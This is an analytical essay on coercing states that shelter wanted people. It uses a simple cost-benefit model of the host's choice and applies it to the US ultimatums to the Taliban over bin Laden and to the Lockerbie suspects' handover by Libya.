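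Selection may also explain one of Sechser's odder results. Challengers that outspent their targets on the military succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 59.6 per cent of the time. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser argues that power emboldens states to make riskier demands, which fail more often. Weak states presumably also choose more carefully when to make threats. The result therefore doesn't show that a smaller army makes threats more persuasive. Similarly, half of the threats accompanied by a show of force succeeded, compared with an eighth of the rest, but states may mobilise troops mainly when they are already serious about carrying out the threat.

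Bratton (2005), in *When Is Coercion Successful?*, complains that scholars use their own definitions of success and reach contrasting findings about the same cases. In Haiti in 1994, the coup leader Raoul Cédras agreed to give up power only after he had confirmed that an American invasion force was on its way. That could count as a last-minute success for coercive diplomacy or as a very short war. Norton also notes Art's own warning that leaders sometimes make threats with no real hope that they will work, to convince voters that they have tried everything. Under Sechser's standard of full compliance, a threat fails if the host closes the camps but keeps sheltering the leader, although the coercing state might be glad of that result.

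So a forecaster who knew nothing else might start with a 30 to 40 per cent chance of compliance, but should be ready to revise that substantially given the facts about a particular host.

### A simple model of the host's choice

The following model organises those facts. It has five quantities, all as the host's rulers see them:

- B is the value of the sheltered actor to them.
- K is the domestic cost of acting against it.
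- H is the harm that the coercing state threatens.
- p is the chance that they suffer this harm if they refuse.
- q is the chance that they suffer it even if they comply.

If the rulers refuse, they keep the actor and expect to lose p × H. If they comply, they lose B, pay K and still expect to lose q × H. They do better by complying if B + K + q × H is less than p × H, which rearranges to:

**B + K < (p − q) × H**

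Suppose that B + K is 30, H is 100 and p is 0.6. If q is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 100, or 50, and the host complies. If q is 0.4, the right-hand side falls to 20. The threat is just as severe and believable, but the host refuses because it is less confident that giving in will end the danger. The break-even point is a q of 0.3.

| Situation, with B + K = 30 | p | q | H | (p − q) × H | Host's choice |
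|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable assurance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | Complies |
| Weak assurance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | Refuses |
| Weak assurance, double the penalty | 0.6 | 0.4 | 200 | 40 | Complies |
| Troops on the border who look likely to invade anyway | 0.9 | 0.7 | 100 | 20 | Refuses |

The numbers are invented, and no intelligence service could measure the real ones precisely. The model is still useful for working out which quantity a proposed measure would change, and whether it would also change another in the wrong direction.

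B is high for a sponsor and may be negative for a host that wants the group gone. An AI system that a government had come to depend on could make B very high. K includes the risk of riots, a mutiny or revenge attacks by the group, so it can keep even a government with no sympathy for the group from complying.

A host can lower K by complying in secret. David Carter's *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012), a statistical study of state support for terrorist groups, found that groups with a safe haven from a sponsor were more likely to be forcibly eliminated by the government they were fighting. Carter argues that the sponsor has a reason to pass on information about the group, because it wants to avoid military operations on its own territory. A simpler explanation is that a group with a fixed base is easier to find. But if Carter is right, some hosts that publicly refuse are secretly cooperating,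 and success rates based on public compliance don't count them.

### Making the assurance believable

In the model, a believable threat means a high p and a believable assurance means a low q. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs both. Governments put far more effort into the threat. Pauly counted threats and assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found an average of thirteen times more threats.

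Steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. For example, the troops on the border in the table raise p, but they raise q by more if the host suspects that the invasion will come whether or not it complies.

Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme case. It destroyed its banned weapons programmes and let in inspectors but never fully accounted for what it had done, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In the model, q had risen to equal p. The right-hand side is then zero however large H is, so a heavier penalty makes no difference.

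A host may doubt the promise because the coercing state wants several things at once. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear weapons programme when sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway. Pauly proposes attaching a separate penalty to each demand, so that meeting one brings some relief. The host may also fear a second government, or a hostile legislature, that never agreed to the bargain. In that case, the coercing state has to show that it can restrain them. A host may also worry that complying will expose past misconduct and bring new punishment. During the 2003 talks over Libya's nuclear programme, the United States and Britain privately showed Libya intelligence they already had, so that a confession would reveal little new.

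Pauly's evidence comes from four nuclear disputes, and it has exceptions. Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003 under a severe threat, with no attempt to reassure it, but it made only partial concessions and moved the work underground. Future promises are also harder to believe because American and British air power helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he gave up Libya's nuclear programme.

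### When the host is willing but too weak

A host government has to win a fight to stop an armed group, whereas a government giving up a nuclear programme can order its own scientists to stop. The model covers only the host's decision to try. But if the coercing state bases punishment on results, that decision also depends on the host's strength.

Suppose the host that complied in the first example has only a 30 per cent chance of making a crackdown work. If it works, the chance of punishment is 0.1. If it fails and the attacks continue, the coercing state treats the host as though it had refused, and the chance is 0.6. q is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.45. The right-hand side falls to 15, which is below 30, so the host does not try. From outside it looks unwilling, and the obvious response is a bigger threat, but that may not improve the crackdown's chance of working.

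The coercing state can make compliance more likely by training and equipping the host's forces, as India did in Bhutan, or by promising not to punish an honest attempt that fails. An unwilling host can exploit that promise by staging arrests and releasing the prisoners a few months later, so the coercing state needs its own way to tell a failed crackdown from a fake one.

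## Issuing an ultimatum: the United States and the Taliban

Once a coercing state judges that a host could comply, it must tell the host what to do. An ultimatum is a demand with a deadline and a threat. The coercing state must decide how much to demand, how long to allow, how much proof to show and whether to discuss terms.

A host state can meet a narrow demand, such as the surrender of one named man, more easily than a broad one, but this leaves the rest of the group in place. A short deadline limits stalling, but it may give the host too little time to find the man or win over its own supporters, and if the date is fixed, everyone knows when to expect the attack. Giving the host proof helps its government justify handing him over but may expose informants. Refusing to negotiate shows resolve, but a host that wants to comply may still have to ask what it will get in return and which court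 will try the suspect.

The United States faced all these choices with the Taliban, and declassified cables record much of what each side said.

### More than 30 requests, 1996 to 2001

Bin Laden reached Afghanistan from Sudan in May 1996, a few months before the Taliban captured Kabul. Sudan was under UN sanctions over another case and was asking American officials how to ease the pressure. The United States wanted Sudan to expel bin Laden but did not ask for custody. No American court had indicted him, and officials doubted that Sudan would hand him over to a hostile country. The 9/11 Commission staff statement *Diplomacy* found no reliable evidence for later Sudanese claims that Sudan had offered him to the United States. The expulsion moved him from a host that wanted better relations with the United States to one over which it had very little influence.

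The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, obtained a State Department summary of U.S. efforts to get the Taliban to expel Osama bin Laden. The Archive's *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004) reports that only three of these approaches came under President George W. Bush. The Taliban's early answers were evasive. In March 1997 a senior Taliban official asked where bin Laden could go, since two countries had already expelled him. That December, according to Gandhi's *The Taliban File* (2003), Taliban visitors to Washington warned that he would move to Iran and cause more trouble there. In April 1998 an American envoy asked the Taliban directly for bin Laden. They replied that they did not control him and that he was no threat to the United States.

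In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, killing 224 people. The United States fired missiles at camps in Afghanistan, and a Saudi mission to collect bin Laden failed. In October the American ambassador to Pakistan, William Milam, told Pakistan's foreign secretary that the matter had to be settled in days, not weeks or months. The UN imposed sanctions a year later.

The two sides then argued about evidence. *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias 2004) summarises the cables. The Taliban's supreme court set a deadline of 20 November 1998 for proof against bin Laden, then ruled the proof insufficient. An aide to Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, admitted that the Taliban had withheld an American video from the court because it contained "nothing new". In February 1999 American officials went through bin Laden's New York indictment with the Taliban's deputy foreign minister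 and offered more evidence if the Taliban sent a delegation to New York, which they never did.

In October 1999 the Security Council adopted resolution 1267, which demanded that the Taliban hand bin Laden to "appropriate authorities" and imposed economic and travel sanctions. The wording left room for a trial outside the United States, as The Washington Post noted in *Taliban Met With U.S. Often* (2001), but the State Department went on insisting on an American court. The Taliban made several counter-proposals:

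- A panel of Islamic scholars would try bin Laden.
- The Organisation of the Islamic Conference or the United Nations would monitor him in Afghanistan.
- Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia and the United States would each choose one Islamic jurist for a panel of three. When the United States refused, the Taliban said they would accept a panel with only one Islamic jurist.
- A court in another Muslim country would try him.

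The Taliban's offer to monitor bin Laden was an offer to restrain him, and they had a poor record of doing so. In November 1998 one of their representatives told the Americans that bin Laden was "totally under control". The next month bin Laden gave interviews in which he urged Muslims to kill American civilians. The same representative explained that the Taliban had let him speak so that he could renounce terrorism, and that bin Laden had tricked them, but he remained their guest. The trial proposals were more serious, but each left open who would arrest him and who would enforce the verdict.

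Resolution 1333 added an arms embargo in December 2000. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that neither resolution had any visible effect on Omar, who cared little about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims. Pakistan kept giving the Taliban military help, which weakened the arms embargo.

The United States also tried to reassure the Taliban. In September 2000 Milam told a Taliban official that the United States was "not out to destroy the Taliban" and that the two sides could have a different kind of relationship once they had dealt with bin Laden. OODA Loop (2005), a security news service, reports that an American diplomat promised an end to international sanctions if the Taliban expelled him. Talks in Frankfurt that November produced nothing. In February 2001 the Taliban hinted that they might trade him for diplomatic recognition, but on 2 July their deputy foreign minister told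 Milam that they still considered him innocent, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

On 10 September 2001 senior American officials agreed on a new plan. An envoy would give the Taliban one more chance, then the United States would increase the pressure and help the regime's Afghan opponents. It would try to overthrow the regime only if that failed. The officials expected the plan to take about three years.

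### The demands of 20 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September, the State Department proposed giving the Taliban 24 to 48 hours to produce bin Laden and his deputies and shut the camps. It did not expect them to comply, according to *Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report.

Mahmud Ahmed, the head of Pakistan's intelligence service, delivered the first version of the ultimatum privately. He flew to Afghanistan on 17 September with three conditions. The Taliban had to extradite bin Laden or hand him to the International Court of Justice, do the same or something similar with 13 of his associates, and close all training camps. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states and cannot try a person, so handing bin Laden to it was not a real option. It is unclear from the cable whether Mahmud or Washington made the mistake. Mahmud reported that the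 response "was not negative on all these points", which could mean that the Taliban had rejected none of the conditions or only that they had not rejected all of them.

Three days later the terms were public and much broader. Bush (2001), in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, told the Taliban to:

1. deliver all the al-Qaeda leaders in Afghanistan to the United States;
2. release all the foreigners they had unjustly imprisoned;
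3. protect foreign journalists, diplomats and aid workers;
4. close every terrorist training camp, immediately and permanently;
5. hand over every terrorist, and everyone in their support structure, to "appropriate authorities";
6. give the United States full access to the camps so that it could check they had closed.

The Taliban could have met the second and sixth demands within days by releasing the eight foreign aid workers they held on charges of preaching Christianity and opening the camps to inspectors. Outsiders could not have confirmed that the Taliban had fully met the fifth demand, to hand over every terrorist and supporter, because nobody had a complete list of them. Bush said that the demands were not open to negotiation or discussion and that the Taliban must act immediately or share the terrorists' fate. He gave no date and did not say what would happen to the Taliban if they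 obeyed.

### Seventeen days of replies

On the day of the speech, a council of about 700 clerics convened by Omar recommended that the Taliban ask bin Laden to leave voluntarily. This fell short of handing him over, and might only have sent him to another country, as Sudan had done. But it gave Omar a religious justification for no longer sheltering him. Omar rejected the recommendation the next day, saying he would neither hand bin Laden over nor ask him to leave.

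The Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan, Abdul Salam Zaeef, kept asking for evidence. The White House refused, saying that publishing it could help suspects still at large. Zaeef's position shifted from day to day in press reports collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy, a group critical of the war. In an interview reported on 4 October, he said the Taliban would check any American documents and then try bin Laden in their own Islamic court. On 5 October he was willing to discuss a trial in another country once he had the evidence. On 6 October he said the Taliban could not hand a Muslim to the United States.

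On 28 September Mahmud went back with eight Pakistani religious scholars and suggested smaller steps. The Taliban could free the aid workers, surrender some of bin Laden's lieutenants, or let Americans see that the camps were empty. Omar agreed only to "think about" the proposals, according to a cable in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011). When Mahmud reported this to the American ambassador, she confirmed that the United States would not negotiate.

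The CIA made the most flexible American offer. Robert Grenier, its station chief in Islamabad, met Mullah Akhtar Mohammed Osmani, the Taliban's commander in the south, on 15 September and again on 2 October. According to Common Dreams (2011), a left-leaning news site, Grenier had authority to offer the Taliban three options: turn bin Laden over, let the Americans find him, or deal with him themselves in a way that took him "off the table".

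In Defense One's *What If I Was Able Stop the Afghanistan War?* (2015), Grenier gives his own account of the October meeting. Osmani said that public American threats had stirred up Afghans and limited the leadership's options, and that Omar could not break his public promise to bin Laden. Osmani offered to have bin Laden killed, but said he would need time to find outsiders to do it. Grenier replied that Washington would see this as a delaying tactic. He proposed instead that Osmani detain Omar, seize the radio station, announce that al-Qaeda had to leave, kill bin Laden and quietly hand over 14 lieutenants. The change of policy had to be public, but the Taliban could keep the rest secret as long as the United States could see the results.

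Osmani said that he would take the plan for a coup to Omar, whom it was meant to remove. Grenier recalls that he pressed Osmani to act alone if Omar refused, and that Osmani answered, "I will do it." Common Dreams says only that Osmani rejected the proposal. On 6 October Osmani telephoned to say that Omar would make some announcements soon but had to calm the Afghan people first. Grenier again urged him to seize power. Osmani agreed to call back by noon the next day but did not.

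American and allied forces began bombing that night, 7 October. In a cable of the same date, Washington asked Pakistan to give Omar a private message. Washington warned of a devastating response if anyone connected with Afghanistan attacked the United States again, and said it would hold Taliban leaders personally responsible. It advised them to hand over all al-Qaeda's leaders if they wanted to survive, and threatened to destroy "every pillar of the Taliban regime". The message combined deterrence with compellence, but the bombing had already begun or was about to, so the Taliban had little reason to think that compliance would prevent it.

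A week into the bombing, the Taliban offered to discuss sending bin Laden to a neutral third country if the attacks stopped. Bush refused. On 17 October *The Guardian* reported that a Taliban minister had gone secretly to Islamabad with a better offer. The Taliban would hand over bin Laden for trial outside the United States without first seeing evidence against him, again in return for a halt to the bombing, according to the report.

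### What the war achieved

The Taliban lost Mazar-e-Sharif on 9 November and fled Kabul four days later. By early December the coalition and its Afghan allies held every major city, and on 22 December Hamid Karzai took office as head of an interim government. The regime had fallen within about two months. The 9/11 Commission credits its defeat to several hundred CIA officers and special forces soldiers, working with Afghan militias and American air power.

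The war was much less successful against the people the United States had demanded. The coalition killed or captured about a quarter of al-Qaeda's known leaders, including its military commander, Mohammed Atef. In December, Afghan forces with limited American support fought al-Qaeda at the Tora Bora caves, but bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, escaped. Almost all the remaining al-Qaeda fighters took refuge in Pakistan's frontier provinces the following spring.

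The invasion destroyed al-Qaeda's safe haven in Afghanistan, at least for a time, but it did not lead to Osama bin Laden's capture. American forces killed him in Pakistan nearly ten years later. The Taliban returned to power in 2021.

### Did Washington throw away a deal?

Milton Bearden, who had run the CIA's Afghan operations in the 1980s, told *The Washington Post* that the Americans kept saying "Give up bin Laden" while the Taliban were asking for help to do it. Some experts on Afghanistan argued that the United States never recognised the Taliban's need for *aabroh*, a face-saving formula. After the American warning of February 1999, Taliban guards moved bin Laden out of his compound in Kandahar and took away his satellite communications, and the Taliban announced that they had lost him. Bearden took this as a hint that bin Laden was no longer under their protection. Karl Inderfurth,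 the assistant secretary of state who led the talks, said the United States had read such statements as an attempt to evade responsibility for handing him over.

Other evidence supports Bearden. Common Dreams' *Taliban Regime Pressed bin Laden on anti-U.S. Terror* (2010) argues from declassified documents that Omar isolated bin Laden after 1998 to stop him plotting against the United States. In November 1999, White House counterterrorism officials discussed whether the Taliban were looking for a face-saving way out. The Taliban's offers also improved under pressure. In 1999 they proposed a trial by Islamic scholars, and in October 2001 they offered to send bin Laden to a third country without requiring evidence.

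Inderfurth came to believe that the requests for evidence were a delaying tactic, and the Taliban's conduct gives that view considerable support. They told American diplomats that 80 per cent of their officials opposed bin Laden's presence, but that Afghans would overthrow them if they gave him up. At the end of 1999 their ministers voted unanimously to stand by him. Omar broke a promise to the Saudis to expel bin Laden, and executed at least one subordinate who opposed the policy.

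Omar's refusal on 28 September 2001 is especially revealing, because he would have lost little by freeing eight aid workers or opening an empty camp. The evidence is imperfect, though, since he had no reason to expect anything in return for a partial step after the United States had said it would not negotiate.

The two readings conflict less if they describe different people. Cables published by the National Security Archive (2009) describe Omar making policy largely alone and moving officials between posts so that none grew too comfortable. His deputy, Mullah Rabbani, reportedly wanted to settle the bin Laden question, though other informants said he fully backed Omar. Rabbani died in April 2001. Bearden may well have been right about many of the envoys, and Inderfurth about Omar, to whom they answered. If so, a deal before September 2001 was unlikely on any terms the United States would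 have accepted.

The October offers are harder to judge. The report of the second rests on an unnamed source close to Pakistan's military leadership, and nobody has shown that Omar approved the offer. It is also unclear whether the Taliban could have taken bin Laden from his bodyguards. The United States could have tested the offer by naming a country and a day for the handover. A pause in the bombing would have given the Taliban and al-Qaeda time to regroup, but without a test nobody can know whether the Taliban would have handed him over.

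### Errors in the drafting

The Taliban received several different demands in less than three weeks, on top of the UN's.

| Date | Channel | Whom to give up | To whom | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | Resolution 1267 | Bin Laden | "Appropriate authorities" | About a month before sanctions |
| 17 September 2001 | Pakistan's intelligence chief | Bin Laden and 13 associates | International Court of Justice, or by extradition | None stated |
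| 20 September 2001 | Bush's speech | All al-Qaeda leaders, every terrorist and their supporters | The United States for the leaders, "appropriate authorities" for the rest | "Immediately" |
| 2 October 2001 | Grenier | 14 lieutenants, with bin Laden killed | The United States, in secret | Two days for a reply, if possible |
| 7 October 2001 | Private message | All al-Qaeda leaders | Not stated | None stated |

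An official in Kandahar who wanted to comply could not have told from the US demands how many men the Taliban had to hand over. If the United States had listed the names and specified one destination and one channel, the Taliban could not have used that uncertainty as an excuse, and Washington could have proved a refusal to other governments more easily.

Bush's refusal to discuss anything was a separate mistake. A government can hold firm on its demands and still discuss how the host will meet them. Grenier himself points out that even finding ways for the Taliban to comply required discussion. If Osmani was telling the truth, the public threats also made giving in more politically damaging for the Taliban at home. A private channel would have let them comply with less humiliation.

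The most serious omission was a promise that the regime would survive if it complied. In September 2000 Milam offered the Taliban a better relationship, but the threat behind his request was weak. A year later the threat was overwhelming, but nobody with authority made that promise. In the model of the host's choice, *p* was low in 2000 and *q* was high in 2001, and either is enough to produce a refusal. In late September 2001 Bush's advisers were still willing to accept a role for Taliban leaders who broke with Omar, but Grenier seems to have been the only American who told the Taliban so, and he had no mandate to promise it.

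An ultimatum can have purposes other than compliance. The State Department expected the Taliban to refuse and planned to build a coalition for war, and it also hoped to split the Taliban's leadership. A demand meant to win over allies need not be acceptable to the host. But its drafters should know whether they are seeking allies' support or the host's compliance, because a refusal of impossible terms reveals little about whether the host would have accepted feasible ones.

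### Errors in the timing

For five years the United States issued warnings without acting on most of them. It did not act when the "matter of days" of October 1998 passed, or follow through on its repeated statements that it would hold the Taliban responsible for bin Laden's attacks. The United States Institute of Peace's *How We Missed the Story* argues that only threats backed by force could have changed the Taliban's behaviour then. That is plausible, though Omar's conduct after 11 September suggests that even a very credible threat might have failed.

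After the attacks the pace changed completely, and the deadline became vague. On 3 October Bush said, "There is no calendar." Leaving the deadline open kept the date of the attack secret, but it also allowed Omar to answer on 6 October as though he had weeks to prepare public opinion. A fixed deadline need not have delayed the war. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had warned on 11 September that major strikes could take up to 60 days to assemble, and the bombing began 17 days after Bush's speech. The United States could have announced a 17-day deadline in that speech, although this would have told al-Qaeda when to leave its camps.

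## Combining sanctions with an acceptable trial: Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

In April 1999, while American diplomats were still asking the Taliban to hand over bin Laden, Libya sent two men accused of the Lockerbie bombing to the Netherlands for trial. Britain and the United States had been demanding the suspects for more than seven years. They secured the handover without a war, through UN sanctions and a trial on terms that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, could accept.

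### The charges and the demands

The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 on 21 December 1988 killed 270 people, including 189 Americans, many of them students going home for Christmas. Their families became a powerful lobby in Washington. In September 1989 another bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA Flight 772, over Niger, killing about 170 people. France suspected Libya and joined the United States and Britain in putting pressure on it.

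The two alleged Libyan agents whom prosecutors charged in November 1991 were Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifa Fhimah. The governments told Libya to:

1. surrender the suspects for trial;
2. accept responsibility for the actions of its officials;
3. disclose everything it knew about the bombing and give access to witnesses and evidence;
4. pay appropriate compensation;
5. stop all terrorism and all help to terrorist groups.

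These were stiff terms, but as Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, point out, Gaddafi could meet them and stay in power.

### What the Security Council banned and what it left alone

| Resolution | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 731 | 21 January 1992 | Urged Libya to respond fully to the demands, with no penalty |
| 748 | 31 March 1992 | Ordered Libya to comply; from 15 April, banned flights to and from Libya and sales of arms and aircraft parts, and called for cuts in Libyan diplomatic staff |
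| 883 | 11 November 1993 | Froze some Libyan funds abroad and banned sales of certain oil equipment |

The sponsors wanted the first vote to be unanimous so they could speak for the whole international community. According to Hurd (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*, they delayed resolution 731 until January 1992, when Cuba and Yemen, two likely opponents, had left the Council. Resolution 731 passed unanimously, but five members abstained on resolution 748.

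None of the resolutions banned the purchase of Libyan oil. Crude oil made up 85 per cent of Libya's exports by value in 1991, and Italy bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya. Germany, Spain and France were also important customers. The trade journal MEES noted in *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Libya* (1993) that the equipment ban could hamper exports, but that this would take years. The asset freeze was also weaker than it looked, because Libya had had time to rearrange its finances.

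Libya's economy still did badly. Output fell by 30 per cent in 1993, and inflation reached 50 per cent in 1994. Army officers also attempted a coup in 1993. Jentleson and Whytock blame the economic problems on a combination of sanctions, falling oil prices and Gaddafi's mismanagement, but nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

### Extradite or prosecute

Libya's legal defence rested on the Montreal Convention, which lets a state either extradite a suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Libya said it had chosen to investigate the men itself and that the United States and Britain would not give it their evidence. But Libya would then have been investigating its own intelligence service.

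Under the Convention, states take disputes about its meaning to arbitration and, if that fails, to the International Court of Justice. In March 1992 Libya sued both governments there. It asked the Court to stop them from forcing it to surrender the suspects during the case. Three days after the hearings on that request ended, the Security Council adopted resolution 748.

On 14 April 1992 the Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives that duty priority over other treaties, so resolution 748 appeared to override whatever rights Libya had under the Convention. The order was only interim, and the Court did not decide whose reading of the Convention was correct.

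In February 1998 the Court ruled for Libya at the next stage of the case. It held that there was a real dispute under the Convention and that it could hear the case, because Libya had filed it before the Council imposed sanctions. It left for a full hearing the question of whether the resolutions had nonetheless defeated Libya's claim. The parties dropped the case in 2003, so the Court never decided that question. But after the 1998 ruling Libya could tell other governments that the world's highest court took its argument seriously.

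### How Libya wore down the sanctions

Hurd argues that Libya used its opponents' own principles against them. The sponsors of the sanctions had justified them as a defence of due process and of the UN. Libya complained that the Security Council was punishing a country before any trial, and that the United States and Britain were demanding documents from Libya while claiming they already had proof. It did not tell other states to ignore the Council, and it offered to deliver the suspects to the UN Secretary-General, to the International Court of Justice or to a UN office in Tripoli. The Council reviewed the sanctions every four months, and Libya used each review to make its case again.

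Libya also publicised other countries' violations of the sanctions while hiding its own smuggling. When Egypt's president flew to Libya in July 1998 with UN permission, Libya called the visit a violation anyway.

Compliance with the flight ban gradually weakened. Libya flew pilgrims to Mecca in 1995, and the State Department accused Niger and Nigeria of unauthorised flights in 1997. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) resolved that its members could ignore the ban from September, and Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic sent planes that month. The flights carried no significant banned cargo, but they made the Council look powerless. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, later said that by rejecting every Libyan proposal the United States and Britain had "boxed themselves into a situation of being the stubborn negative ones".

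Legal argument was probably not the only thing that won over African governments. Hurd mentions a report that the Gambia sent a plane to thank Libya for paying the Gambia's overdue UN contributions.

The dates suggest that the United States and Britain acted more because they expected states to abandon the sanctions than because states had already done so. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, recalled discussing other options with her British counterpart over Christmas 1997, as the chances of keeping the sanctions in place faded. The two governments made their offer on 24 August 1998, a week before the OAU's deadline and before most of the African flights.

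### The parts of the compromise

The offer was close to one Libya had already made. Gaddafi proposed a trial in a neutral country in March 1992. In December 1994 Libya took out full-page newspaper advertisements proposing that a Scottish court try the men in The Hague. The United States and Britain had called such ideas a "nonstarter" before they presented a very similar plan as their own in 1998.

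Three Scottish judges would try the suspects under Scottish law and procedure, and anyone convicted would go to prison in Scotland. Britain could therefore say that its own courts were trying them. The judges would sit without a jury, which dealt with Libya's complaint that publicity had made a fair Scottish jury impossible.

The Scottish court would sit at Camp Zeist, a disused American base in the Netherlands, so Gaddafi could tell Libyans that he had not handed their countrymen to the United States or Britain. The arrangement required special British legislation and a treaty under which the Netherlands let the court run the site during the trial.

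Resolution 1192, adopted on 27 August 1998, made sanctions relief closer to automatic. Resolution 748, as printed by the Dutch official gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen (1992), kept the sanctions in force until the Council decided that Libya had complied, and the United States or Britain could veto that decision. In resolution 1192, the Council agreed in advance to suspend the sanctions on two conditions, which SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on Libya* lists as the arrival of the accused in the Netherlands and Libya satisfying the French judicial authorities about the UTA bombing. Annan would report when Libya had met both conditions, and the Council did not need to vote again. France never got its own suspects, and a Paris court convicted six Libyans in their absence in March 1999.

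Gaddafi still feared that the trial was a first step towards overthrowing him. In a letter of 17 February 1999, Annan passed on an assurance that the United States and Britain did not intend to interview the suspects about anything unrelated to the trial. He added that the two men "will not be used to undermine the Libyan regime".

American aircraft had bombed one of Gaddafi's homes in 1986, so he had little reason to take Washington's word, and the choice of intermediaries mattered. Nelson Mandela, South Africa's president, had backed a neutral trial in October 1997, when he travelled to Tripoli by road to respect the flight ban. His envoy and Prince Bandar bin Sultan, the Saudi ambassador to Washington, carried proposals between the two sides, and in March 1999 Mandela announced in Tripoli that Libya would hand over the suspects. If the United States or Britain had broken its word, it would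 have embarrassed Mandela and the Saudis as well as angering Gaddafi.

In the model of the host's choice, these terms changed almost every variable except the size of the threat. The neutral site reduced K, the domestic harm to the host from giving way. The limit on questioning reduced B by making the men less likely to reveal other secrets. The automatic suspension of sanctions and the mediators reduced q, the chance of punishment after compliance.

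Critics of the deal, including some of the victims' relatives, say that it shielded the regime by putting two agents on trial but not their superiors. Hurd partly supports them, describing the assurance as a promise that the investigation would not go beyond the two suspects and counting it among Libya's gains. The words quoted from Annan's letter are narrower. They limit what investigators could ask the two men, but not what prosecutors could prove. The judges concluded that the plot was Libyan in origin, but nobody senior stood trial at Camp Zeist. Gaddafi would probably not have handed over the suspects without some protection for the leadership.

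### From the handover to the end of UN sanctions

The two men arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. On 31 January 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. The acquittal is some evidence that the trial was genuine.

In 2007 a Scottish review commission found that Megrahi's conviction might have been a miscarriage of justice. Scotland released him in 2009 because he had cancer, and he died in Libya in 2012. Scottish judges rejected a posthumous appeal in 2021.

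In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion, or up to $10 million for each victim. For each victim, it would pay $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when Washington took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The families had been the strongest opponents of any concession to Libya, and this schedule gave them a financial interest in ending the sanctions. The Security Council lifted the UN sanctions in September 2003 through resolution 1506.

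| Demand of 1991 | What Libya had done by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|
| Surrender the suspects | Yes, but to a Scottish court in the Netherlands |
| Accept responsibility | Yes, for the actions of its officials |
| Disclose all it knew | No full public account |
| Pay compensation | Agreed to $2.7 billion, in stages |
| Stop supporting terrorism | Largely; it expelled the Abu Nidal group in 1999 and closed training camps |

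### The case against Abu Agila Mas'ud

The case is still open because of the gap in disclosure. In December 2020 the United States charged a third Libyan, Abu Agila Mas'ud, with making the bomb. Gaddafi had been dead for nine years, and rival governments were competing for control of the country. Armed men took Mas'ud from his home in Tripoli in November 2022, and he was in American custody the next month. The prime minister in Tripoli later acknowledged that his government had cooperated. This time the United States got a suspect for trial in Washington without offering a neutral court, but it was dealing with a weak government that wanted its support.

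Mas'ud has pleaded not guilty, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US delays Lockerbie bombing trial over new evidence*. The judge postponed his trial in August 2026, two days before jury selection, so that his lawyers could study newly discovered evidence. In September she was considering 19 January 2027 for the start of jury selection, according to ABC News' *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man charged in 1988* (2026). She expected the trial to last about two months, and the witness schedule will have to allow for Ramadan (Combs, *Lockerbie bombing trial will factor in Ramadan for witness testimony*, 2026). Mas'ud faces up to life in prison. Prosecutors allege that he and others acted at Gaddafi's direction, which the trial at Camp Zeist largely did not examine.

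### Why Libya handed the men over

The case for sanctions is that Libya badly wanted them lifted and eventually met most of the original demands. An American spokesman said in 1998 that seeking relief from sanctions was the only diplomacy he saw Libya doing. Without sanctions, Britain and the United States would have had no suspension to offer. The pressure may also have improved Libya's own offers. In 1992 it proposed a trial in a neutral country, and in 1994, after the Council had tightened the sanctions, it proposed a trial before a Scottish court.

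Economic damage does not explain why the handover came in 1999. It was worst in 1993 and 1994, when Libya was already offering something close to the final deal. After that, Washington and London made most of the concessions on where to hold the trial.

Hurd therefore calls the result a compromise in which Libya also won something. Libya delayed the handover for years, protected its leadership, and gained prestige in Africa for resisting the West. His account explains well why the two governments changed their position, but less well why Libya then took more than seven months to accept terms so similar to its own.

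Those months are the best evidence that the assurances to Libya mattered. Libya was under less pressure to settle because the flight ban was breaking down, and the main terms of the trial hardly changed. Annan's letter and the mediators' guarantees were new, and the suspects left Libya less than seven weeks after the date of the letter. The evidence is not conclusive, because Libya was also bargaining over where the men would serve any sentence, and the Council had threatened further measures if they did not arrive promptly.

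*They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of Libya's nuclear decisions, argues that Libya held out because it did not trust its opponents' promises, even when their threats were severe and believable. According to the study, the 1998 deal tied UN sanctions to Lockerbie and American sanctions to Libya's weapons programmes, so Gaddafi could settle one dispute without settling the other. However, the study's strongest evidence concerns the 2003 weapons talks, not the handover of the suspects.

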